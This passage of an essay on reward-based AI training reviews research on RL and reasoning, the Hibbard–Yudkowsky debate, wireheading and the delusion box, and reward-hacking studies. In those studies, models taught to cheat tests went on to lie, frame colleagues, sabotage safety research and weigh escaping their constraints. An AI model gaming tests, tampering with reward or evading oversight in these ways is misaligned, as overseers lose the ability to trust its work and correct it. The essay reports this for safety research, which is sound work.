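With so many attempts, a model might get the right answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have about a 64% chance of finding the right one in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems. In GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the base model solved 25 problems on which it was right less than 5% of the time. For 24 of them, at least one right answer had sound reasoning. The pattern also held in programming, where passing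 every test by guesswork is almost impossible.

The researchers also tested whether the trained model's reasoning was new by measuring the probability that the base model would produce it. The reasoning matched what the base model was already most likely to write. This test used only two AIME problems, so it is much weaker evidence than the comparison of scores.

Yue and colleagues concluded that current training on checked outcomes makes models more efficient without giving them fundamentally new reasoning. They did not extend this conclusion to reinforcement learning in general, and suggested that better exploration, longer training or tasks with many rounds of action might change the result.

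The base model's correct answers are also less useful when they appear only among many samples, because someone who gets 128 answers to a maths problem still has to find the right one. This is easy with a program that can check the answers, but most people who ask a question don't have one. Training on checked outcomes uses the checker in advance, so the user can do without it later.

### Better sampling without reward

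If reward mainly makes a model favor answers it already finds likely, a better way of choosing answers might work as well as training with reward. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tests this with a method called power sampling, which raises the probability of every complete answer to the fourth power and rescales the results to add up to 1. An answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

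Developers have long done something similar one token at a time, by sampling at a low "temperature", but the two methods can give opposite results. Suppose that an answer can start with A or B. There is only one way to continue from A, and the complete answer has a probability of 40%. There are three ways to continue from B, each with a probability of 20%. Looking at the first token alone, B is ahead by 60% to 40%, and raising these to the fourth power leaves A with a 16% chance. Power sampling compares complete answers instead:

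A's new share = 0.4<sup>4</sup> ÷ (0.4<sup>4</sup> + 3 × 0.2<sup>4</sup>) = 0.0256 ÷ 0.0304 ≈ 84%

This favors a step that leads to one strong line of reasoning over a step that leads to several weak ones. No computer can list every possible answer, so the program approximates the result, without any training, reward or checker. It writes part of an answer, picks a random point in it, rewrites everything after that point, and decides whether to keep the new version by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the two versions. It repeats this many times as the answer grows.

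Karan and Du compared power sampling with GRPO on three small models. Their tests included MATH500, a set of competition maths problems, and HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. The GRPO versions had been trained only on mathematics.

| Model and test | Original model | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
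| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

On mathematics, power sampling improved the first Qwen model 87% as much as GRPO did, and low temperature alone improved it two thirds as much. On programming, power sampling did better than GRPO with all three models. Its answers also stayed varied, so it did not fall behind when many attempts were allowed.

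The Phi results are less impressive than they look, because GRPO barely improved that model even at mathematics, which suggests that the training went badly. Power sampling also requires extra computation for every answer. Karan and Du estimate that it generates 8.84 times as many tokens, whereas GRPO requires extra computation only once, during training.

Power sampling works only as far as a model's more probable answers are also more likely to be correct. If the model gives a wrong method most of the probability, power sampling will make it use that method more often. A checker can correct this by giving the wrong answer a low score, as long as the model sometimes tries another method.

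In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues found that some Qwen models improved at mathematics when trained with rewards unrelated to whether their answers were right. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues explain that a model samples its likely answers more often, so those answers receive random rewards more often and become even more likely. If all the training questions are about mathematics and the likely answers are mostly right, the model improves. When they used random rewards on a broad mix of questions, the model's choices became more random and its abilities declined. A rise in a maths score after reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from the content of the rewards.

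### Copying a model that reasons

Distillation trains a model on demonstrations written by a stronger model. Yue and colleagues compared a Qwen maths model with a version that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The distilled version solved more problems than the base model at every number of attempts they tried. Unlike training on checked outcomes, distillation enabled the model to find solutions that it could not find before.

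*s1* (2025) describes a model trained only on 1,000 demonstrations, which were questions with written-out reasoning selected from 59,000 samples. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes the model's reasoning as strong. The model also appeared to do better the longer it reasoned. The researchers controlled the length either by cutting the reasoning short or by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop.

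*It's Not That Simple* questions what this second result means. Models that had not learned from the 1,000 examples showed the same pattern, and most of it came from cutting the reasoning short. Stopping a model halfway through a calculation lowers its score, so the score will rise with length even if reasoning beyond the normal length doesn't improve it.

A thousand examples cannot contain much mathematics, so the s1 model must have learned most of what it knew during pretraining. The examples probably taught it to use that knowledge in long, careful solutions. But the examples came from a reasoning model of the same type as OpenAI's o1, and Yue and colleagues name large-scale training on checked outcomes as the main reason for that type's success. The s1 model therefore probably benefited from reward-based training that it did not undergo itself, much as the manioc cook learned to avoid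 cyanide without being poisoned.

Training on demonstrations can also weaken a model's other abilities. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that training on maths solutions lowered models' scores on six tests of other abilities by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, while reinforcement learning left those scores almost unchanged.

### When reward builds something new

The strongest evidence that reward can create new methods comes from a small artificial task. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a model from scratch to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules. One rule might turn "ae" into "c", and another "bc" into "a". The model then had to reduce a long string to a single letter, and it received a reward of 1 for the right letter and 0 otherwise.

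The model could write only 256 tokens per problem, too few to solve the harder problems by applying one rule at a time, so it needed shortcuts. For example, it could turn "bae" directly into "a", because "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a". The researchers knew every rule, so they could check whether each shortcut was valid or a mistake that happened to work.

The pretrained model failed all 1,024 attempts at each of the 32 hardest test problems. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. For the first 5,000 rounds of training, it mostly got better at applying single rules. Then it began to combine rules, and by about round 12,500 it used these combinations more often than single rules.

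Abdulsalam and colleagues compared this with a simpler method that trains the model to copy its own successful answers. Copying worked faster at first but soon stopped helping. A successful answer may contain an invalid step that happened to do no harm, and a model that copies the whole answer learns that step as well. GRPO also learns from failures. Invalid steps turn up more often in failed answers than in successful ones, so GRPO makes those steps less likely.

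The main result also held for Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on simplifying logical circuits. After training, it found valid short solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before. It could also apply what it had learned to a type of problem that had not required that method in training. In both cases, though, the model could already do the simple steps, and reward taught it to combine them.

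NVIDIA's ProRL study had made a broader claim in 2025. As Abdulsalam and colleagues summarise it, a model trained with reinforcement learning for long enough can solve some problems that it previously could not solve even with a very large number of attempts.

Other results suggest that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on how the model was trained beforehand. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* applied reinforcement learning to models partway through pretraining and raised their GSM8K scores, both with one attempt per problem and with 32. When the models learned from demonstrations first, reinforcement learning mainly made them more reliable. Learning from demonstrations can't fully explain Yue and colleagues' results, because their maths models also went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. But those models had finished pretraining, and some fell behind their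 base models only when given more than 32 attempts.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems at the edge of a model's ability, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then uses reward to make the new skills reliable. The models improved whether they had one attempt at a problem or 256. However, the teacher supplied the new reasoning, so this is at least as much a success for demonstrations as for reward.

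### How rare is too rare?

Clay and colleagues measured how often a model must already succeed for reward to work. They rewarded models only for exactly reproducing a line about a box of chocolates from the film *Forrest Gump*. A model that initially produced the line about 3.5% of the time made no progress for 40 training steps, then learned to produce it reliably. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned to.

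The threshold depends on the number of attempts and the kind of reward. With a success rate of 0.5%, about 92% of groups of 16 answers contain no success, so the model rarely has anything to learn from. More attempts would produce more successes. Clay and colleagues also tried a reward for partial success, based on how many letters the model would have to change to get the line right. They report that with this kind of reward, models can learn behavior they almost never produced before. It works like the light on the lock and has the same drawback, since someone has to know what counts as progress.

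Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that whether reward creates abilities depends on whether the model ever produces a complete solution and whether it can carry out each step separately.

| What the model can do beforehand | What reward is likely to do | What else may help |
|---|---|---|
| Produces complete solutions now and then | Make them reliable | Little else is needed |
| Carries out each step but rarely combines them | Teach the combination, if some attempts succeed | Easier problems first, or a few examples of combining steps |
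| Cannot carry out some of the steps | Very little | More pretraining or demonstrations |

Yue and colleagues' models mostly fit the first row, and Abdulsalam and colleagues' fit the second. In Qu's own experiments with three small models, some could carry out each step reliably but did not improve with reward, because they never produced a complete solution during training. After they trained on a modest number of examples that combined the steps, reward produced large gains.

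This is the most convincing account of the dispute so far, although Qu tested it only on artificial tasks. Under this account, reward could also contribute more over time. A model that learns to combine two steps reliably can use the combination as a single step in a harder problem, much as Hibbard's chess player turns a successful plan into one move of a longer plan.

### Evolution strategies

Some researchers want to replace reinforcement learning with methods closer to natural selection. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used a method called evolution strategies to adjust every parameter of language models that have billions of them. In its basic form, the method makes many copies of a model, changes each copy's parameters slightly at random, and scores the copies on a task. It then moves the original model's parameters towards those of the copies that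 scored well.

GRPO generates different answers and calculates how to change the parameters to make the good ones more likely. Evolution strategies vary the parameters directly, so they don't need this calculation or have to assign credit to individual tokens. Qiu and colleagues call evolution strategies a fundamentally different alternative to reinforcement learning.

The difference matters to engineers, but the method still depends on a reward. It needs a score for how well each copy performed, and that score determines what the model learns to do. Under Hibbard's proposed regulation, an inspector would want to see the score for the same reasons as any other reward. Power sampling is a clearer example of avoiding reward, because it uses only the probabilities that a model learned by predicting text.

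### The "Era of Experience"

David Silver and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote "Reward is enough", think reward will soon matter much more. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that models trained on human data are approaching the limits of what such data can teach. They expect the next generation of AI to gain superhuman abilities "by learning predominantly from experience", meaning from the results of its own actions. Sutton also presented this argument in a talk, *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), at a conference held by Amii, the Canadian institute where he works.

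The Decoder connects the essay to Sutton's shorter 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson". In it, Sutton argued that AI researchers keep trying to build their own understanding into programs, and that general methods that learn with more and more computing power keep overtaking those programs. Pretraining could support either side of this argument, because it is a general method that improves with more computing power but it learns from human knowledge.

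Silver is pursuing this idea at a new company. Fortune (2026) reported in January that he had left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. In a podcast the previous April, he had called language models powerful but limited by human knowledge. "We want to go beyond what humans know," he said, and he thought this would require a method that lets AI discover things for itself.

*Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by the investors Sonya Huang and Alfred Lin, describes the company's plan to build a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge, from basic motor skills to scientific breakthroughs, through its own experience, with "No pre-training. No imitation." NVIDIA has agreed to design computing infrastructure with the company. These announcements show that investors and NVIDIA take the idea seriously, but they aren't evidence that it works.

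AlphaGo Zero, Silver's best evidence, succeeded without human examples, but a game of Go always ends with a winner, so even random play produces rewards. A program that answered maths problems with random letters would almost never earn a reward. R1-Zero could learn from right and wrong answers because its base model already solved about one AIME problem in six.

A superlearner would therefore need a world with many easy successes that lead gradually to harder ones. Huang and Lin say that the agent will learn in "a world built to teach it", so the company apparently plans to supply one. The designers would have to decide what the world contains and what it rewards, which is a large amount of human input even if none of it is text.

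People who defend pretraining can accept that human data has limits and that discovering something new requires testing it, and still think that an agent should begin with what people already know. A chemist who had to rediscover the periodic table before looking for a new antibiotic would waste most of a career. In *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026), a blogger who supports Silver and Sutton's direction notes that fixed datasets describe only the past. This is a good reason to let models keep learning after pretraining, but it doesn't justify skipping pretraining.

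An agent can also learn from experience without reward, as Tolman and Honzik's rats did when they learned the layout of a maze before finding any food in it. Silver and Sutton could be right that AI needs to act in the world to surpass human knowledge, even if most of what it learns by acting comes from prediction.

If Ineffable Intelligence succeeds, it will have built the kind of machine Hibbard had in mind in 2003, one that does all its learning in pursuit of its reinforcement values. Today's language models, by contrast, do most of their learning before they receive any reward.

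## How values trained by reward go wrong

Hibbard wanted reward to make machines safe as well as intelligent. In 2001 he rejected safety rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, because rules are ambiguous and a super-intelligent machine could search them for loopholes. He preferred to make the machine want people to be happy.

Hibbard proposed to do this in two stages. First, fairly simple machines would learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then permanently build what those machines had learned into a more powerful machine as its innate values. Human happiness would reinforce whatever the machine had been doing, and unhappiness would discourage it. Hibbard warned against reducing these values to a single number such as average happiness, because a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people.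 He wanted the machine to care about each person, as a mother cares about each of her children, and to have no interests of its own.

Yudkowsky used this proposal as a warning in a draft book chapter that he circulated in 2006. He suggested that a machine with such values might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces, which would satisfy its smile detector without making anyone happy.

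### Telling things apart and classifying them

Hibbard objected that anyone able to build a super-intelligent machine could also build one that recognises human expressions better than people do, and that such a machine would not mistake a molecular picture for a person. Yudkowsky agreed that it could tell the two apart, but said that this was a different problem from deciding whether both count as smiles. A machine can detect the difference from the images alone, but it needs a rule that the images do not contain to decide whether both are smiles.

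The number of possible rules is large even for a very small image. Suppose an image has four squares, each black or white. There are 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 possible images, and 2<sup>16</sup> = 65,536 rules for dividing them into smiles and non-smiles. If a trainer labels ten of the images, 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 rules get perfect marks on those ten but differ on the other six, each of which could go either way. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 points has 2<sup>65,536</sup> possible versions, so a trainer can label only a negligible fraction of them.

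A learner must therefore favour some rules over others before it sees any examples, a tendency that computer scientists call inductive bias. More computing power helps it find a rule that fits the examples, but does not make it favour the rule the trainer had in mind.

In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky illustrated this with a story he had heard in several versions and could not trace to a source. Researchers trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, using 50 photographs with tanks and 50 without. It then classified 100 new photographs correctly, but in the army's own tests it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather, which was a failure only because the army wanted to detect tanks.

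The happiness machine's circumstances would change in a similar way as it grew more powerful. While it was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, so its trainers would see good behaviour whether it had learned the right rule or a wrong one. At that stage they would never see it make molecular faces, so they could not correct it for that. Yudkowsky argued that once it was powerful enough to make them, correction would come too late, because a vast number of artificial smiles would outweigh the trainers' frowns.

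### Hibbard's replies

Hibbard considered the scenario inconsistent because it assumed a machine intelligent enough to take over the world but unable to recognise a human being. In his message of 15 June 2006, he accepted that the machine had to classify things as people do, and explained how it could learn to. People mostly agree on what a human is, and they rely on such agreement to understand each other. If the machine were rewarded for classifying things as people do, it would learn the same categories. People would dispute some cases, but they would agree that a molecular smiley face is not human.

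In the revised design Hibbard published in 2004, one set of processes would keep learning to recognise people and their emotions, reinforced by agreement from the people it currently recognised. Another set would learn how to act, reinforced by the happiness that the first set recognised. Long-term happiness would count heavily, so that the machine would not give people brief pleasures that made them miserable later.

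The 2004 paper also addressed the danger Hibbard had seen in averages. Suppose two people have happiness scores of 8 and 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, so the average is 5. If the unhappy person dies and drops out of the calculation, the average rises to 8. Hibbard suggested that the dead might stay in the calculation at the lowest possible score. The average would then fall to 4, so the death would reduce the machine's reward.

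This is a sensible repair, but the design has another weak point. People's agreement corrects the machine, but the machine determines who counts as a person. If it came to count artificial figures as people, their agreement would confirm the mistake. Yudkowsky made much the same objection, expecting the new machine to mass-produce things that, by its own standards, resembled programmers approving of its definition of happiness. He added that even a perfect definition of a human smile would not be enough, since the machine could fix people's faces in a permanent smile.

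Hibbard was probably right that a capable machine can learn what people mean by "human" and "happy", since language models already use such words much as people do. But a machine can know how people would classify a molecular face without using that knowledge to decide what to pursue. Hibbard's revised design does use it that way, which makes it better than a fixed smile detector. However, the design also gives the machine a reason to influence the people who judge it, for example by persuading them to say they are happy.

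### Means that become ends

The argument about smiles involves three different problems. A reward can measure the wrong thing, as when a machine is rewarded for smiles but people wanted happiness. An agent can tamper with the reward, such as by making its camera register smiles that nobody gave. Training can also leave a machine with some other aim, like keeping its trainers in the room because they were always there when it earned a reward.

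Careful designers can still measure the wrong thing, because their beliefs about how to reach a goal affect what they reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people ultimately want with what they think will help them get it.

Suppose a language school gives a tutoring program 5 points when a student passes the final exam and leaves, and 1 point for each week of practice, because practice helps. With a discount factor of 0.9 per week, if a student is ready for the exam now, passing immediately is worth 5, but practising forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The program therefore earns the most reward by never letting the student take the exam. The only fault is that the weekly reward is too large. If the school cut it to 0.4 points, endless practice would be worth only 4, and the program would send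 the student to the exam.

### The delusion box

Tampering is harder to prevent by adjusting numbers. It is also called wireheading, after 1950s experiments in which rats could stimulate their own brains through wires. According to *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky argued early on that AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, would find ways to control its own reward channel. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) extended the argument to agents that do not use reward.

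Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box" between an agent and the world. Everything the agent observes passes through the box, which the agent can program to replace those observations with any others. Ring and Orseau compared four agents, all modelled on AIXI, that differ in what they value.

| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A reward that arrives with its observations | Sets the reward to the maximum |
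| Goal-seeking | Observations that indicate it has reached its goal | Produces those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of what it will observe next | Produces a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out as many theories of the world as possible | Does not use it consistently |

The knowledge-seeking agent has little use for the box because it learns nothing about the world from observations it has written itself.

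The reward-seeking agent will use the box before it is certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and let r be the average reward, between 0 and 1, that it expects for honest work if the box does exist. Using the box is then worth more than P × 1. Not using it is worth less than P × r + (1 − P) × 1, which generously assumes that honest work earns the full reward in any world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box by the time that:

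P > 1 ÷ (2 − r)

The agent switches at a probability of about 67% if honest work earns a reward of 0.5, and at about 91% if it earns 0.9. A higher reward for honest work delays the switch, but only the full reward would prevent it.

Ring and Orseau then let the world alter the agent's own program. In a simplified case, the best reward-seeking agent behaved exactly like an agent whose only aim was to survive. Once a reward-seeking agent has set its reward to the maximum, it can gain more only by keeping it there longer, so it would still have a reason to stop people from switching it off.

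The proofs and arguments concern ideal agents that nobody can build, and the problem they describe is not specific to reward. The goal-seeking agent also deceives itself, because its goal refers to what it observes rather than what is actually there. Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes a remedy in which the agent computes its utility function from its model of the world.

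### What training leaves behind

Ring and Orseau started with an agent that tries to get as much reward as possible. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that training with reward does not usually produce such an agent. He was writing mainly about methods that adjust a policy directly, where reward strengthens the computations that led to it, whether or not they were about reward.

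If someone enjoys a pizza with friends after work, the enjoyment makes them more likely to meet those friends again, return to that shop and order the same thing. It strengthens a desire for enjoyment itself only if that desire helped lead to the meal. By Turner's test, a true reward-seeker reliably chooses reward without pizza over pizza without reward.

Turner also imagined a robot whose trainer presses a button to reward it for putting rubbish in a bin. Ring and Orseau's agent would take the button. Turner's robot has learned to notice rubbish, pick it up and drop it in the bin, but it has never pressed the button, so training has not reinforced pressing it. If the robot is clever enough to work out what the button does, it can also predict that pressing it would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and ignores rubbish, which is a bad plan by its present aims. Turner thinks people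 avoid addictive drugs for a similar reason.

Turner argued that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. This was a reply to the common objection that training selects policies that earn a lot of reward, and a policy that cares only about reward should earn the most. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in which researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right.

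Turner's reply is weaker for a system that trains on many different tasks, because trying to score well helps on all of them, while running to the right earns nothing in a mathematics problem. Turner acknowledged that a broad mix of tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward. In 2025 he also conceded a point he had overlooked, that language models have read about reward before their reward training starts. The thought "this will score well" can therefore occur early, and training can strengthen it. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still expects that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously.

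Some evidence supports his view. In 2024 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, trained language models on a series of tasks that offered increasingly serious ways to cheat, to see whether the models would go on to alter their own reward, which nobody had trained them to do. They did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. That is rare enough to suggest that they were not mainly seeking the reward itself, but that it happened at all is a reason not to rule out tampering.

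It is often impossible to tell which aim a model has from its behaviour alone. A model may write a correct program to help the user or to pass the test. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research try to distinguish these aims by instilling contrasting beliefs in models.

### When cheating spreads

In most reward hacking by language models, the model finds a way to pass a test without doing the task. This involves neither tampering nor a desire for reward as such. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of what else a model learns when this succeeds. According to CyberScoop's *New research finds that Claude breaks bad*, the researchers started with a pretrained model and taught it to pass the tests in programming exercises without solving the problems.

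As expected, the model learned to cheat all the time. It also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to programming exercises. It lied about its goals, cooperated with hackers, framed colleagues and sabotaged research on AI safety. In one scenario, a hacking group offered to free the model in return for a favour. The model refused, but in its written reasoning it weighed the chance to lose its safety constraints against the risk of getting caught.

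The Decoder reports that after further training on people's preferences, the model behaved well in ordinary conversation but still misbehaved in programming work. A developer who tested it only by chatting would have missed the problem.

Another method, called inoculation prompting, worked better. The researchers added an instruction to the training prompts saying that cheating was allowed. The model still cheated, but it did not start misbehaving in other ways.

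Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, independently repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available model. They used 103 programming problems whose tests they had deliberately made incorrect, so honest solutions tended to fail. As in Anthropic's study, the prompts included hints about how to cheat. Jose and Stastny measured misbehaviour by averaging ten scores, including tests of whether the model would blackmail someone to avoid monitoring or frame a colleague to gain influence.

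| Training | Did the model learn to cheat? | Wider misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed tests, runs in which the model discovered cheating | Yes, almost 100% of the time by the end | Rose as the cheating began |
| Flawed tests, runs in which it did not | No | No such rise |
| Flawed tests, with permission to cheat in the prompt | Yes | About the same as in models that never cheated |
| Repaired tests | No | Low |
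| Documents in favour of cheating, then flawed tests | Yes, and sooner | Highest |

The last row shows a test of whether developers can inoculate a model in advance. Jose and Stastny first trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, because it helps developers find faults. The model came to defend this view even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than models that had not been trained on the documents. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five runs without documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents had no effect, the chance that all four runs would score higher than the other five would be 1 in 126, or less than 1%.

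Jose and Stastny think the documents failed because they had to override a link the model had already learned between cheating and bad character. When other documents linked cheating to particular ethical opinions, a new association, models that learned to cheat also adopted those opinions. If this is right, the reward strengthened the cheating, but much of what came with it depended on what the model had learned from predicting text.

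Both teams told the models about the loopholes, so the studies do not show how often models would find them unaided. Jose and Stastny report that another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from permission to cheat in the models they tested.

The comparison between the first and third rows is nevertheless a serious problem for Hibbard's regulation. Both groups of models had the same scoring rule, and both learned to cheat. One group became broadly untrustworthy and the other did not, because a few words in the prompt changed what the cheating meant. An inspector who examined only the reward would have found no difference between the groups.

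### The case for designing better rewards

Byrnes argued that perception should not learn from reward, but he would keep reward for choosing actions. He expects AI developers to return to agents that learn mainly by reinforcement, and he thinks their safety will depend on the reward function, which gets very little attention. A textbook on reinforcement learning may spend 300 pages on how to maximise a reward and a few paragraphs on what the reward should be. He says neuroscientists have similarly neglected the brain's reward function.

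In *Reward Function Design*, he asks which reward functions, if any, would produce agents that do not ruthlessly seek power. He takes human social instincts as evidence that such functions exist, since people learn from reward and many of them grow up to be kind and to respect rules. If researchers understood how those instincts work, they might be able to build something similar into a machine.

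He does not claim to know the answer, and one of his examples shows why the question is difficult. Suppose designers penalise an agent for lying. They can only penalise the lies that someone detects, so the reward function actually penalises getting caught. The agent could learn either to be honest or to lie more carefully. A better lie detector would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

The argument from human kindness is encouraging but incomplete. People with similar innate rewards become generous or cruel depending on their experiences, so a machine would need a suitable upbringing as well as a suitable reward. People also have roughly equal abilities, so they can restrain one another. Hibbard himself wrote in 2001 that giving people super-intelligence would be dangerous because they are selfish and do not love everyone. A reward function that makes most people behave tolerably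 might not make a far more powerful machine safe.

So far, the experiments are stronger evidence against particular rewards than against reward in general. When Jose and Stastny fixed their tests, the models had nothing to gain by cheating and did not become untrustworthy. Errors like the confusion over what counts as a smile can also arise without reward, since the network in the tank story learned from labelled photographs. A designer who replaced reward with labelled examples would still have to worry about which rule the machine had inferred.

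Reward adds a danger of its own. A labelled photograph trains a network toward the same answer however the network reaches it, but a reward for passing a test reinforces any method of passing it, including ones the designer never considered. A more capable learner can find more of these methods. Anthropic's researchers considered it technically difficult to block them all, so they tried giving the model permission to use them instead. Repairing 103 programming problems is feasible, but nobody can check every way a machine might make people appear happy.

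Hibbard was right that the choice of reward matters a great deal, and the repaired tests support him. But the agent that learned to run to the right and the models that had permission to cheat suggest that a machine's reward does not reliably predict what it will pursue. A regulator would have to examine what a machine had learned, including what it learned before its first reward.

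## AI that plans towards stated goals instead of reward

A designer who doesn't trust reward can build a machine that plans towards a stated goal. Yudkowsky had such a machine in mind when he told Hibbard that his own design had no positive or negative reinforcement. Other researchers have since replaced reward with a utility function, a set of preferred observations, or a photograph of the desired result.

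### Subgoals that borrow their value

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, described a machine whose one top goal, or "supergoal", is Friendliness, his term for benefiting people and not harming them. Every other goal is a subgoal, desirable only while the machine predicts that it will serve the supergoal. Similarly, someone who drives to work wants to open the car door, but no longer wants to after losing the keys and deciding to take the train.

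The machine chooses an action by comparing the futures it predicts with and without that action. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, doing A has a desirability of 23.75 and not doing it 8.94, a difference of 14.81. An event with an 83% chance of leading to A then has a desirability of 0.83 × 14.81 = 12.29. If the goal A serves becomes less important and the difference falls to 10.06, the event's desirability falls to 8.35. A model-free learner would need further trials to learn that the event had become less desirable.

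Yudkowsky thought that deliberate reasoning could also serve the functions of pain and pleasure. Suppose a robot is crossing a room, gets distracted and slips on a banana peel. It can work out that the distraction caused the fall, then give less priority to whatever distracted it and more to the routines that had suggested watching the floor. It could even improve a routine that had almost worked. This method assigns credit by explaining what happened, which requires a machine that already understands a good deal about itself.

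A young machine would lack that understanding, so its programmers would tell it which subgoals are useful, and it would treat their statements as evidence. Suppose it gives a 10% probability to the idea that curiosity leads to discoveries. It expects its programmers to say so 90% of the time if the idea is true and 0.01% of the time if it is false. Out of 100,000 possible worlds, counted as in the thunderstorm example, the programmers say it and are right in 9,000, and say it and are wrong in 9. Hearing them say it therefore raises the probability to 99.9%. The machine then adopts curiosity without being rewarded for it, but this requires it to trust its programmers already.

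Nobody has built this machine, but Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a much simpler goal system with the same distinction between means and ends. It counted pieces and assessed positions, but Yudkowsky points out that pieces matter in chess only as a means to the supergoal, which is winning.

### Would a machine delete its own reinforcement?

In the December 2002 message that Hibbard quoted, Yudkowsky argued that a machine run by reinforcement would break down as soon as it could rewrite itself. It would judge every change to its program by its current goals. Because the reinforcement system's function is to change those goals, keeping it could only make them less likely to be achieved. One of the first changes the machine approved would therefore be to "delete the reinforcement system".

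Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky seemed to be assuming a crude form of reinforcement learning with no world model. This doesn't answer the argument, since a machine with a good world model would be better at predicting that reinforcement would change its goals. Whether it would delete the reinforcement system depends on what those goals are. A machine whose goal is future reward would protect the source of its reward, or take control of it. A machine that has acquired a different goal, like Turner's rubbish-collecting robot, might delete the system. But a machine that treats its present goals as possibly mistaken has a reason to keep whatever corrects them. Yudkowsky relied on this in his own design, in which the machine treats even its supergoal as a probable description of what it should pursue, open to correction.

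He took the danger of self-modification from a real program. In 1983 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat described Eurisko, which invented its own rules of thumb and scored each one for usefulness. One rule quickly reached nearly the highest possible score, 999, by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule made a valuable conjecture. Lenat eventually put a small part of the code where the program could not change it.

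Yudkowsky thought that sealing off code would work only for early systems. A more capable machine would have to recognize for itself that filling its own success counter was a fault. He expected it to do so because a future with a full counter and nobody better off would be bad by the standard of its current goal, which is the reason Turner later gave about his robot. This is a good argument about a machine that already has the right goal and understands it, but it doesn't explain how the machine gets that goal.

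### What the top goal means

In his 2003 critique, Hibbard complained that the institute's guidelines set no rigorous standards for words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken", which the machine was supposed to use to revise its own supergoal. The full definition of Friendliness was even harder to apply. The machine would have to know most people well enough to separate what all humans share from what varies between them, and then work out a form of altruism from the shared part. Only a super-intelligent machine could do that, so something else had to guide its learning until it became super-intelligent. The guidelines left this to the programmers, and Hibbard expected the corporations and governments that employed them to choose profit or military power.

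Yudkowsky answered that a young AI should not be acting in the real world. If it had to, it "might as well" do what its programmer said, perhaps with a veto of its own. Hibbard agreed that a young AI should have limited access to the world, but pointed out that it could not learn what people share without access to many of them. He preferred to start with simple measures of human happiness.

The objection is strongest for the supergoal itself. The machine can eventually test the programmers' claim that curiosity leads to discoveries by being curious, but no experiment will show that they have defined Friendliness wrongly. The machine can only compare their definition with other things people say and do. But Hibbard's machine has the same difficulty with the meaning of happiness, as the argument over molecular smiles showed.

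### Uncertainty about the goal

Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) proposed an agent that can start planning before anyone has settled its goal. It begins with a pool of possible utility functions and a probability for each, and it revises these probabilities as it gathers evidence. *Value learners & wireheading* explains that the agent looks through every possible future and weighs it by the utility functions that the evidence in that future would support:

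score of an action = sum over futures of (chance of the future × its average utility)

average utility of a future = sum over utility functions of (chance that the function is right, given that future × the function's score for the future)

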